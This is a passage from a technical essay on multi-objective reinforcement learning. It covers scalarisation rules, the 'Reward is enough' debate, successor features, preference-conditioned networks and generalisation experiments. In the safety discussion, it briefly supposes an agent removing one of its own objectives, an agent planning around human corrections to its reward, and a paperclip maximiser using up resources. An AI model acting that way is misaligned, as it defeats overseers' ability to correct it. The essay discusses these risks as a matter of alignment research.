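Vamplew and colleagues describe outcomes like (4, 4) as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of undominated outcomes. On a graph of food against water, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes. If the middle option were (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and it would have the highest weighted sum whenever the food weight was between 0.4 and 0.6.

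Context-dependent weights do not solve the problem. As an animal grows hungrier and its food weight rises smoothly from 0 to 1, its choice jumps from (0, 10) to (10, 0) when the weight passes one half. It never takes the balanced option, even when it is equally hungry and thirsty.

The minimum rule ignores extra food while water is the worst objective, but Skalse and Abate point out that almost any such rule has a smooth version. Their soft version of the maximum rule averages the scores J₁, …, J_k on the *k* objectives, but gives higher scores more influence:

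(J₁e^(αJ₁) + … + J_k e^(αJ_k)) / (e^(αJ₁) + … + e^(αJ_k))

The positive number α controls how sharp the rule is. Replacing α with −α gives the lower scores more influence and so approximates the minimum. When α is 0.1, this soft minimum gives each extreme option 2.7 and the balanced option 4. As α approaches zero, the rule becomes a plain average and the extremes win by 5 to 4. Smooth rules suit learning methods that improve a policy in small steps, because a small change in behaviour then produces a small change in the score.

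### Averaging before or after applying the rule

The animal could also toss a fair coin to choose between the two extremes. On average it would get 5 units of each, and the minimum of (5, 5) is 5, which beats the 4 from the balanced option. But each toss leaves it with either no food or no water, so the minimum of every outcome is 0. The coin toss therefore beats the balanced option only if the animal averages the outcomes before taking the minimum.

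Researchers call the two criteria scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR). If **R** is the vector of returns from one run of the policy and *u* is the rule, then:

- SER maximises u(E[**R**]), the score of the average outcome.
- ESR maximises E[u(**R**)], the average score of the outcomes.

For a weighted sum the two are always equal. They can differ for any non-linear rule when outcomes are uncertain.

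SER is appropriate when the results of many runs are added up before anyone uses them, as when a fleet of vehicles delivers food and water to a shared store. ESR is appropriate when each run has to be acceptable by itself. For example, a patient who has one course of treatment is not helped if its benefits and side effects balance out across all patients.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose the animal tosses the coin every day and stores what it collects, so that only the smaller of its two totals at the end of a period matters. Over two days, the expected smaller total is 5 with the coin and 8 with the balanced option. The coin first does better at 16 days, when its expected smaller total is 64.3 and the balanced option's is 64. Alternating between the extremes would be better than either, giving 10 of each every two days, but the animal would have to remember what it collected the day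 before.

When the rule is the minimum, ESR is ordinary expected utility with a scalar reward equal to the smaller of an outcome's two amounts. SER ranks (4, 4) above each extreme but below a coin toss between them. This violates the independence condition, so no assignment of one number to each outcome can reproduce SER's choices.

Non-linear rules also cause trouble for standard algorithms, which rely on the Bellman equation. This equation defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that many ways of limiting risk are non-linear and produce returns that do not add up in this way. If an animal collects (10, 0) one day and (0, 10) the next, the minimum rule scores each day as 0 but the two days together as 10. As before, including the running totals in the state solves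 the problem, but it gives the agent many more states to learn about.

### Thresholds and soft maximin

A thresholded priority requires the agent to reach a set level on one objective before it attends to another. The agent compares options on the first objective, treating any amount above the threshold as equal to the threshold, and uses the second objective to break ties. If options are written as (food, water) and the threshold is 3 units of water, (4, 4) and (0, 10) tie on water and both beat (10, 0). The agent chooses (4, 4) because it has more food. Under a strict priority for water without a threshold, it would have chosen (0, 10).

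The agent's choice depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is 5 units instead of 3, only (0, 10) reaches it, so the agent gets no food. A designer could make the threshold rise with thirst, but would then have to specify how.

Smith and colleagues wanted a rule that needs no threshold, protects every objective against large losses and still responds to gains. Their soft maximin rule transforms each value *x* in the vector and adds up the results:

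- f(x) = ln(x + 1) if *x* is above zero
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if *x* is zero or below

Gains therefore bring diminishing returns, while the penalty for a loss grows exponentially with its size. An action worth 10 on one objective and −2 on another scores 2.4 − 6.4 = −4.0, so the agent would rather do nothing, which scores 0. A plain sum would give the action 8. In the earlier example, the rule scores (4, 4) at 3.2 and each of the two extremes at 2.4.

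If the values are an animal's current levels of food and water, this rule makes its priorities depend on its needs, as the additive utility formula did. If food is at −2 and water is at 1, another unit of food raises the score by 4.7, and another unit of water by 0.4. Swapping the levels swaps the two figures. But the rule responds to context only when it affects the levels. It would not adjust to a new owner who cared more about one objective unless someone rescaled that objective.

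Smith and colleagues tested the rule on BreakableBottles, a task that Vamplew and others designed. An agent moves along a row of five squares, collecting bottles at one end and delivering them to the other. It can carry one or two at a time, and an episode ends when it has delivered two. If it carries two, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a middle square, where the bottle breaks. The primary objective gives 25 for each delivery and −1 for each step. The safety objective gives −1 when a bottle is on the ground. The experimenters judged the agent by its primary reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the ground at the end, a measure the agent never saw.

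Fetching the bottles separately takes 8 extra moves. Carrying both past three middle squares creates about a 27% chance of a breakage, so the expected penalty is roughly 14. Fetching them separately is therefore better on the hidden measure, although an agent that considered only the primary objective would carry both.

Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the experimenters repeated every condition 100 times. They also used three other tasks. In UnbreakableBottles, the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, it can take a shortcut but should close the doors behind it. In Sokoban, it has to push a box out of its way without getting the box stuck in a corner. The table gives the average hidden score during training.

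| Task | Soft maximin | Thresholded priority | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 | 10.8 | −15.0 |

By the end of training, soft maximin and the thresholded rule did equally well in every task except Sokoban, so soft maximin's advantage in BreakableBottles came from making fewer serious mistakes while learning. Halfway through training, the thresholded agent sometimes stood still after picking up two bottles, because it could not put one down and moving risked a breakage. Soft maximin avoided this because it always gave the primary objective some weight. In a second experiment, rounding the values more and more coarsely before applying the soft maximin formula made it respond in jumps and lowered performance in BreakableBottles, which supports this explanation.

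Much of soft maximin's advantage over the plain sum in the table came from the original scale of the rewards. When the experimenters multiplied the safety reward by 100, the plain sum scored 6.1 in BreakableBottles and 10.9 in Sokoban, close to the best results for any rule. Soft maximin scored −3.5 and 3.8 with the same multiplier.

In another experiment, an agent moved between a food square, a drink square and an empty square, and collecting either resource used up some of the other. The agent's state included its past totals. An agent that simply summed its rewards settled on one resource, while agents using soft maximin or an earlier exponential rule by Rolf alternated between them. The experimenters then added a gold square and made gold worth 16 times as much as food. The soft maximin agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, and the agent using Rolf's rule spent 40, because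 Rolf's rule assigns almost no value to further gains once an objective is well above zero.

### Putting objectives on one scale

Smith and colleagues list this dependence on scale as an unsolved problem, which they call objective calibration. As with food and water, someone must set an exchange rate between the objectives, or one may dominate the rest.

With a weighted sum, the designer only has to find the right weights. If the designer starts measuring water in half-litres instead of litres, the numbers for water double, and halving its weight restores the original choices. Under soft maximin, a change of units also changes the shape of the trade-off. A loss of 1 on one objective needs a gain of about 4.6 on another to balance it. If a change of units turns that loss into 2, the gain has to be about 594, and for a loss of 3 it has to be more than 190 million. The rule also depends on where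 each objective's zero is set, since that determines what counts as a loss. A thresholded priority is safer in one respect, because converting the threshold to the new units preserves every choice.

Smith and colleagues propose rescaling each objective so that its values lie an average distance of 1 from zero, and perhaps letting the agent learn the scale, but they have not yet tried this. It could go wrong if circumstances changed. In a long drought, for example, most of the values for water would be very negative, and rescaling them would make a severe shortage look ordinary.

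Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, suggests a way to choose when the weights are unknown. For each undominated option and each possible set of weights, the decision-maker divides the option's weighted sum by the highest weighted sum available with those weights. The option's index is the lowest of these ratios, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest index. If the amounts are non-negative, the lowest ratio always occurs when all the weight is on one objective, so the index is the option's lowest share of the best available amount on any objective. The index is 4/10 for (4, 4) and 0 for each extreme.

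Because the index uses shares, changing the units has no effect on it, but the choice depends on which options are available. If (6, 3) joins the three original options, its index is 0.3 and (4, 4) still wins with 0.4. Adding (20, 0) then doubles the best available amount of food, which lowers the index of (4, 4) to 0.2, so (6, 3) wins. The preference reverses even though neither option has changed and (20, 0) itself has an index of 0. This is a form of context sensitivity, but perhaps not a desirable one.

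### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues claimed that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They treated multi-objective learning as a specialised problem and argued that solutions to such problems do not usually generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximising a scalar reward also solves the specialised ones.

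Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums can never favour an outcome like (4, 4), and that no single number can represent a strict priority. They argue that scalar rewards are a special case of vector rewards, since a learner built for vectors can treat a scalar as a vector with one entry. A learner built for scalars can use a vector only after someone has combined its entries into one number, which loses information.

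The two sides mean different things by "general". Silver and colleagues start with a goal that already includes the trade-offs, and want one learning method that works for any such goal. Vamplew and colleagues want to leave the trade-offs open. The (4, 4) example is a stronger objection to linear combinations than to scalar rewards, since a scalar reward can express the minimum rule under ESR if the state includes the running totals. Strict priorities, and SER with a non-linear rule, are more serious counterexamples to scalar rewards because they violate the conditions for expected utility.

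Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vector rewards make it easier for an agent to adapt. They describe a self-driving car whose designers combined travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use into one reward. If the price of fuel rises sharply, someone has to redefine the reward and the car has to learn a new policy. A car trained with separate objectives could switch at once if it had already learned policies for different priorities. Their claim that a scalar reward encodes a single, fixed weighting is true of the first car, but a designer who foresaw the problem could have included the price of fuel in the state and varied it during training.

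Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology that evolution favours reproductive success but produces animals with many separate drives, including hunger, thirst and social bonding. Even salt intake involves several signals, from taste receptors to detectors of salt concentration in the blood. This is good evidence that animals do not simply compute reproductive success and maximise it, but weaker evidence about whether their reward is a scalar or a vector, because an animal's brain might combine many signals into one number before it chooses. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on a scalar could develop internal rewards for several objectives, but they think building in the objectives from the start is more practical.

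The third argument concerns safety. Silver and colleagues imagined that an agent given a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even set up a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this with a thought experiment in which an AI system that maximises paperclips uses up all available resources. They contend that even if a scalar reward is enough to produce general intelligence, it is not enough to align that intelligence with human interests. They propose a cycle in which the agent learns policies for many trade-offs, an overseer selects one, and a review of the results leads to a different selection or to new objectives. For example, if a parrot got loose in an automated factory, an agent that had never weighed animal safety against production could recognise its uncertainty about the right trade-off and ask a person or shut down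 safely.

Smith and colleagues add that each objective can limit excessive optimisation of the others. For example, an agent that pursues both happiness and autonomy has a reason not to confine people in a comfortable cage. They also acknowledge that more objectives can interact in more ways, which may make the agent harder to predict, and that an agent with conflicting objectives might have an incentive to remove one of them. A scalar reward could include the same safety terms, so separating the objectives does not by itself provide this protection, but it does let a reviewer see the trade-offs and change them. The pebble collector's main fault is that its reward leaves out everything except pebbles, and a vector reward with the same omissions would be no safer.

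### Is a vector just a more complicated scalar?

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, raised an objection in a comment on the article by Smith and colleagues. An agent that calculates a vector of values V and applies a scalarisation S could equally well be described as an ordinary agent with the single objective S(V). He still gave two reasons to use vectors. People can inspect V, and they can change S while the agent is running. He thought V might usefully have thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. He thinks the brain does something similar to changing S, adding points to a plan that involves eating when the animal is hungry and subtracting them when it is nauseous.

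Smith and colleagues replied that their agent learns a separate value for each objective, then combines them when it selects an action. They would accept Byrnes's description if the agent combined the objectives in the reward. The two designs can behave differently. Suppose one plan brings a loss of 2 followed by a gain of 2 on the same objective, and another brings neither. If the agent applies soft maximin to each plan's total, the plans tie at 0. If it applies the rule to each reward separately, the first plan scores −6.4 + 1.1 = −5.3, so the agent avoids it. Combining the objectives in the reward therefore makes the agent more averse to temporary losses and, according to the replies to Byrnes, also slows learning.

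How far Byrnes's objection succeeds depends on when the rule S is applied. If S is fixed and applies to each reward vector, the agent has a scalar reward and Byrnes is right. He is also right about ESR, provided the state includes the running totals. Under SER with a non-linear rule, S(V) is still a single number for each policy, but it is not the expected sum of any scalar reward that depends only on the outcomes. S(V) is therefore a more complicated objective rather than a more complicated reward.

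Changing S is harder to assess, because a scalar reward can also depend on context. If the agent observes the weights as part of its state, and has trained with many different weights, it can change its behaviour as soon as they change. A vector agent can't represent anything more in this case, but it has an advantage when someone wants a rule that nobody anticipated. Suppose the agent has only used weighted sums, and its owner now wants it to maximise the smaller amount. An agent that has stored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) can apply the new rule immediately. An agent that has stored only weighted scores may be unable to recover the amounts, and would then have to gather new experience or go back to records that include them.

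This advantage has a limit, because each stored vector describes what happens if the agent follows its old policy after the next action. Suppose going right yields 4 units each of food and water, or (4, 4), while going left leads to a fork with 10 units of food one way and 6 of water the other. An agent with weights of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for water would take the food at the fork, so it stores (10, 0) for going left. If the weights are then reversed, going left looks worth 1 and going right 4, so the agent goes right. Going left and taking the water would have been worth 5.4. To find that plan, the agent needs another stored policy, a model of the environment it can plan with, or more learning.

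A context-conditioned scalar can even do better when the context changes predictably. If thirst is part of the state, an agent can learn to drink before crossing a dry plain, though it isn't thirsty yet. If the agent instead applies today's weights to all future food and water, it plans as though its needs will never change.

A person who inspects the vector can see that the agent expects to gain speed by giving up some safety, which a single score would hide. But the entries are predictions that may be wrong, and they cover only the objectives that someone chose to include.

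### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, using signals such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels as rewards. They acknowledge that pursuing one such signal does not seem to suit a general-purpose assistant that has to follow each user's wishes.

Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a scalar reward. This reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asked to get fitter, or use exam results if the user asked for help with Spanish. Feedback about the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal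 and the measured signals as the goal below. They hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

In MORL terms, the measured signals are a vector and the network is a scalarisation that depends on context. The proposal therefore provides much of what Vamplew and colleagues wanted, since the trade-off can change with the user and over time. The main difference is that the network combines the signals before the reward reaches the agent. If the network changes how it combines sleep and exercise, the agent's existing value estimates still reflect the old mixture, unless the agent has learned to predict the signals separately or to take the user's goal as an input. The feedback must also contain enough information about the trade-off. A report of dissatisfaction shows that something is wrong, but not whether the reward gave too much weight to steps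 or too little to sleep.

Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it did serious damage. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, and accept that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes replied in *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*. He interprets the proposal as a system that chooses coefficients for perhaps 100 measurements, such as a user's body mass index or a company's profits. If every combination of those measurements would lead a very capable agent to behave dangerously, being able to choose among them does not help. For example, an agent rewarded for a user's fitness might force the user to exercise. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". He also doubts that people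 could keep correcting the reward, because an agent that plans well enough would plan around the corrections. For less capable agents, he expects that people can still notice bad behaviour and adjust the reward to fix it.

His criticism applies to vector rewards too. If the agent received the same 100 measurements separately, and the user could change the rule for combining them at any moment, the agent would still respond only to what was measured. A threshold or a soft minimum would allow some policies that no weighted sum selects, and could stop the agent from sacrificing one measured objective for another. But neither rule could protect the user's freedom to skip a workout unless one of the measurements recorded that freedom.

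## Agents that handle trade-offs they were not trained on

An agent may act badly under weights it was not trained on, even if it is told exactly how much each objective counts. (A later section covers where such weights come from.) It can immediately rescore its actions from stored predictions, as in the earlier fork example, but those predictions are for what happens if it keeps following its old policy. Storing several policies and switching between them solves much of this problem.

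### Successor features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to reuse what an agent has learned when its reward changes but its environment does not. One of its motivating examples is an animal that values food and water differently depending on how hungry and thirsty it is.

The method describes each step by a list of features, φ, such as the amounts of food and water obtained. The reward is

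r = φ · w,

where *w* is the list of weights and the dot stands for the weighted sum. If φ₀ holds the features of the current step, φ₁ those of the next and so on, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a given policy is

Q(s, a) = E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …].

Every term contains the same weights, so we can move them outside the sum:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w.

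The list ψ contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. An agent learns them as it would learn a vector of values, treating each feature as a reward. They generalise Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state.

Successor features depend on the environment and the policy, but not on the weights. If a policy will bring 8 units of food and no water, it is worth 7.2 to an animal with weights of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for water. If the weights change to 0.5 each, the animal can work out that the policy is now worth 4 without any new experience.

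### Switching between stored policies

Barreto and colleagues combine successor features with a rule they call generalised policy improvement. The agent stores several policies, each with its own successor features ψᵢ. Given new weights, it scores each action by the best result that any stored policy would achieve afterwards, and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = the action *a* that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w.

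The agent repeats this calculation in every state, so it can switch between stored policies along the way. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state, provided the successor features are exact. If the estimated values are wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy.

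For example, suppose an animal at a junction can take a ridge path, where it gets 3 units of food and 3 of water, or a valley path with two stops. It has time to take only one resource at each stop. The first stop has 6 units of food or 2 of water, and the second has 2 of food or 6 of water. The animal has already learned two policies, a hungry one with weights of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for water, and a thirsty one with the weights reversed. Both go through the valley. The hungry policy takes food at both stops and gets 8 units of food and no water. The thirsty policy takes water at both and gets 8 units of water and no food.

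Now the animal needs food and water equally, so each weight is 0.5. Either stored policy would earn 4. The table, which ignores discounting, shows what the animal does instead.

| Place | Best score for each action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | Valley 4, ridge 3 | Valley |
| First stop | Food, then the thirsty policy: 6. Water, then the thirsty policy: 4 | Food |
| Second stop | Food 1, water 3 | Water |

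It collects (6, 6), which is worth 6. This is the best available result, and neither stored policy achieves it.

The rule fails if the ridge is slightly better, for example if it offers 5 units of each resource. The stored policies are still the best ones for the weights that produced them, and the valley still scores 4 at the junction because each stored policy collects only one resource there. The ridge now scores 5, so the animal takes it and misses the 6 it could have had in the valley. This happens because the animal scores each action as if it will follow a single stored policy afterwards, while the best route through the valley needs both policies.

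### How much the animal can lose

Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best possible policy for the new weights:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε).

Here φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and the distance is from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has stored a best policy. An agent should therefore do well on a trade-off close to one it has already learned.

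The bound is often too loose to be useful by itself. In the example with the better ridge, suppose γ is 0.9, the ridge gives its reward immediately, and the two valley stops give theirs one and two steps later. The animal then loses about 0.13 by taking the ridge. With a φ_max of 7.07 and a distance of 0.57, the bound allows a loss of 80, although the best trip is worth only about 5.

An agent could shrink the bound by training on a grid of weights, so that any new weights are close to some it trained on. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. The same policy is often best at neighbouring points, so the agent may need to store fewer policies than there are points.

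In practice, the method can work far from the trained weights. Barreto and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm 12 targets but trained it on only four, and its performance on the other eight also improved. Each feature measured the distance to one target, and each task put all the weight on one feature, so no mixture of the training weights could produce a test task. But the features already included the distances to the test targets, and moving towards one target often brings the arm closer to others. The test shows that the arm could handle new combinations of quantities it already recorded, which is easier than reaching a goal it had never measured.

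They also tested an agent that crossed four rooms to reach a goal, collecting or avoiding three types of object on the way. The reward for each type changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, and that method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. This agent had to estimate the weights from its rewards and kept learning during each task, so its advantage came partly from faster learning.

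### Doing more with fewer policies

If the stored policies include a best one for every possible set of weights, the agent can act optimally whatever the weights are. Researchers call such a collection a convex coverage set. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that the set's size often grows exponentially with the number of features.

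Their alternative uses the option keyboard, in which a second policy, the meta-policy, chooses the weights the agent applies in each state. These can differ from the weights that represent its actual preferences. In the example with the better ridge, the meta-policy could apply the hungry weights at the junction, so that the valley scores 7.2 and the ridge 5. It could keep those weights at the first stop and switch to the thirsty weights at the second. The animal would then collect (6, 6) with the same two stored policies.

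Alegre and colleagues give an algorithm for deciding which policies to store. It starts with one policy, trains the meta-policy on a selected range of weights, and looks for weights under which the keyboard cannot produce the best action. If it finds any, it trains a new policy for one such set of weights and repeats the process. They prove that the finished agent is optimal for every weighted sum of the features and never needs more stored policies than the coverage set contains. The proof assumes that each round of training succeeds fully.

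In Minecart, a standard test with three features, the agent came close to the best possible performance with only two or three stored policies. In another test, a robot arm had to move a block, with two to eight features. The new method outperformed the one from *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022), which builds a coverage set, and its lead widened as the number of features grew. Both methods had the same amount of experience, but the new method had to use half of it on the meta-policy.

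The keyboard can also handle some goals that no weighted sum of the features expresses. In one game, the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other. It succeeded using policies it had learned for weighted sums, while a standard deep Q-learning agent starting from scratch failed. But the keyboard agent first had to train its meta-policy on the new goal, so it learned faster but could not solve the task immediately.

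### Networks that take the weights as an input

An agent can train one network that receives the weights along with the state, instead of storing separate policies. Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration, an early version, added the weights to the inputs of a value function. Axel Abels and colleagues later used a single neural network for all weights. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) identified a weakness in how such networks learned and proposed the envelope algorithm to correct it.

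The older update is weak because it uses only what the network predicts for the current weights. Suppose the network is training with a food weight of 0.8. For the next state, it predicts (2, 6) with that weight but (7, 1) with a food weight of 0.2, because it happened to discover each outcome while training on the weights that favor the other. At a food weight of 0.8, (2, 6) scores 2.8 and (7, 1) scores 5.8, but the older update still uses (2, 6).

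The envelope update searches over weights as well as actions. Its target for the current state is

y = r + γQ(s′, a*, w*),

where a* and w* are the action and the weights that maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′) over all actions a′ and all weights w′. The score always uses the current weights *w*, so the agent borrows a plan from other weights but judges it by its present needs. If the current step brings 2 units of food and γ is 0.9, the target is (2, 0) + 0.9 × (7, 1) = (8.3, 0.9), whereas the older update would give (3.8, 5.4). This is the same maximisation as in generalised policy improvement, but the agent performs it while learning.

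Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to the best achievable score for every set of weights. Their practical algorithm approximates the search with a random sample of weights, and the proof does not cover its neural network. They tested it against Abels's approach in four settings. The first two scores in the table measure how well the agent recovered the coverage set, where 1 is perfect. The other two are average weighted scores under random weights.

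| Test | Objectives | Older update | Envelope update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine treasure hunt | Time, treasure | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Fruit tree with 64 fruits | Six nutrients | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant booking dialogue | Success, brevity | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario | Five, including coins and survival | 163 | 321 |

The Mario result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 147. On the fruit tree, both methods were close to optimal with 32 fruits and did worse with 128. Every fruit is best for some set of weights, so the network has to store more policies for a larger tree.

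Yang and colleagues also hid the weights from a trained agent and gave it only scalar rewards. With its network fixed, the agent searched for the weights that earned the most reward, which took very few trial runs. In six fruit-tree tasks, the weights it inferred put between 75% and 96% of the total on one nutrient, a different one each time. It could adapt this quickly because its network was already trained to act on the weights it was given, so it had only six numbers to find.

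### The cost of preparing for every weighting

There are infinitely many possible weightings, but an agent does not need infinite data to prepare for them. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study an agent that first explores without knowing the weights and must then plan for any weights a customer chooses. Suppose there are *S* states, *A* actions, *d* objectives and *H* steps in an episode. To come within ε of the best policy for every weighting at once, their algorithm needs roughly

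min(d, S) × H³SA/ε²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about min(d, S) × H²SA/ε² in the worst case, so only one factor of *H* separates the two results.

By this formula, an agent with five objectives needs about five times as much data as an agent with one, regardless of the number of contexts. This is the clearest theoretical answer to the problem of needing separate data to learn each preference. The agent learns how its environment responds to its actions, and it can use that knowledge for every weighting of its objectives. During exploration it favours actions it has rarely tried, so that it learns the whole environment well enough to plan.

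Wu and colleagues compare this with preparing for every possible reward function, which replaces min(d, S) with S. With 1,000 states and five objectives, that would take about 200 times as many episodes. The difference comes entirely from knowing that the future reward will be a combination of five specified quantities.

The analysis also covers customers who choose new weights before each episode, perhaps in the order that is hardest for the agent. The agent's total shortfall over *K* episodes then grows in proportion to √K, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. An agent that keeps to one fixed policy can fall short by the same amount per episode indefinitely. The results extend to non-linear rules for combining the rewards at each step, if the rules are bounded and change smoothly with the weights. But they apply only to environments with a fairly small number of states.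 The formula is impractical for a robot that sees through a camera, because there are far too many possible images.

### Between the trained weights and outside them

Most experiments on new weights test interpolation, because the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If training includes the extremes, where one objective has all the weight, every other set of weights lies between them.

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that reads a pair of weights at the start of each prompt, for either humour and helpfulness or harmlessness and helpfulness. Training used 11 pairs, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They then tested the model on four random sets of new pairs. Its behaviour still followed the order of the weights, with no obvious loss of quality, and in most cases it beat an earlier method that also put the trade-off in the prompt. Other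 models scored the responses, so the test does not show that people would notice the intended differences.

Interpolating by averaging two trained networks takes less computation but is less reliable. When He and colleagues averaged language models, the order of the results matched the weights almost perfectly, but the averaged models offered a narrower and poorer set of trade-offs. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a failure with two policies for a simulated running cheetah, one using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6. Although both policies started from the same random network, every average of their parameters performed poorly. Averaging networks trained for similar goals therefore does not always produce a good compromise between those goals.

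The rule for combining objectives also affects how easy interpolation is. With a weighted sum, the best policy can change abruptly, as when the earlier animal switched from all water to all food at a weight of one half. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove that one smooth, non-linear rule avoids such jumps. Under mild conditions, each set of weights has a single best return vector, which changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. A network therefore has a smooth function to learn, at least in the finite problems the proof covers.

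The choice of training weights also matters. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) cites evidence that language models with weights in their prompts became easier to steer when their training weights covered a narrower range. The range can also shrink by accident. Some algorithms relabel old experience with the trade-off the agent actually achieved instead of the one it was aiming for. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Relabelling replaces all the weights requested during that episode with the narrow trade-off the falling robot achieved. The envelope algorithm avoids this problem because it relabels experience with randomly drawn weights.

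Extrapolation is harder. It arises when training leaves out the extremes, or when something the agent used to want becomes harmful. Suppose the food in the valley and on the ridge has spoiled, so the weights are −0.5 for food and 0.5 for water. An animal that has stored only the hungry policy correctly scores the valley at −4 and the original ridge at 0, and chooses the ridge. It misses the 8 units of water in the valley, worth 4, because it has no policy that collects them. The formula ψ · w still scores each stored policy correctly for any weights, but the agent may not have stored a good policy for those weights. A network that takes the weights as an input may also make wrong predictions when the weights are unfamiliar.

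### Checking that the weights control the agent

An agent can accept weights as an input and ignore them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) showed that standard scores may not reveal this. One score, hypervolume, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the agent's results dominate. Another, expected utility, uses the agent's best result for each set of weights, even if the agent produced it under different weights.

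The researchers trained agents on three games, with 30 runs for each method, and tested the best run of each under 30 evenly spaced sets of weights. In Snake, an agent that never received the weights beat the weight-conditioned agent on both scores. They therefore propose measuring the rank correlation between each objective's weight and the agent's return on that objective. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher return.

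| Game | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding death 0.96, food −0.16, eating corpses −0.66 |
| Multiplayer battle game | Experience points 0.74, avoiding death 0.52, towers 0.06 |

The agent drew new weights from the whole range throughout training, so these failures don't come from extrapolation. Some low values may not be failures by the agent. With three objectives, raising one weight also changes the balance between the other two, and a snake trained with most of the weight on survival may live long enough to eat more corpses. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that the design of the rewards, the training process or the game could be responsible.

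When an agent does respond to a change in weights, it can respond immediately. Halfway through a game of Tetris, the experimenters moved all the weight from combos and fast drops to rotations, and the agent soon began rotating pieces much more often, without retraining.

Robotics researchers now use such agents to control humanoid robots. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) and *PCHC* (2026) each describe a single policy that a user can steer by changing the reward weights. *PCHC* adds the rewards for the essential task separately, so even an unfamiliar set of weights cannot switch them off. This also limits the trade-offs the user can choose.

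### New environments

Successor features separate what the agent wants from how the environment works, and new weights change only what the agent wants. If a flood blocks the second stop in the valley, the animal's predictions of food and water are wrong whatever the weights, and it has to relearn them.

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well agents cope when the environment also varies. They ran eight multi-objective algorithms on six types of environment, five times each, although some algorithms could not run on every type. They changed features such as gravity, friction or the layout of a maze after each training episode. The score is the normalised hypervolume of an agent's results divided by that of the best known results for the same environment, so an agent that scores 1 does as well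 as specialists.

| Environment | Best algorithm's score |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Lava maze | 0.37 |
| Running cheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario | 0.07 |

In one maze, a specialist followed the best routes while the general agent wandered at random among the goals. The experimenters also held one Mario stage out of training. Scores on it were close to zero, although it looked like several of the training stages. Scores on the training stages were also poor, so the low scores on the held-out stage reflect the difficulty of learning many environments at once as well as a failure to generalise.

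The same experiments gave some support to vector rewards. On six versions of the hopping robot, several multi-objective agents earned more of the standard scalar reward than an agent trained only on that reward. The best weights favoured speed on ordinary ground, and both speed and keeping the body upright on slippery ground. Teoh and colleagues conclude that perhaps no single scalar reward works best for training in every environment, even if the goal is always to move forward.

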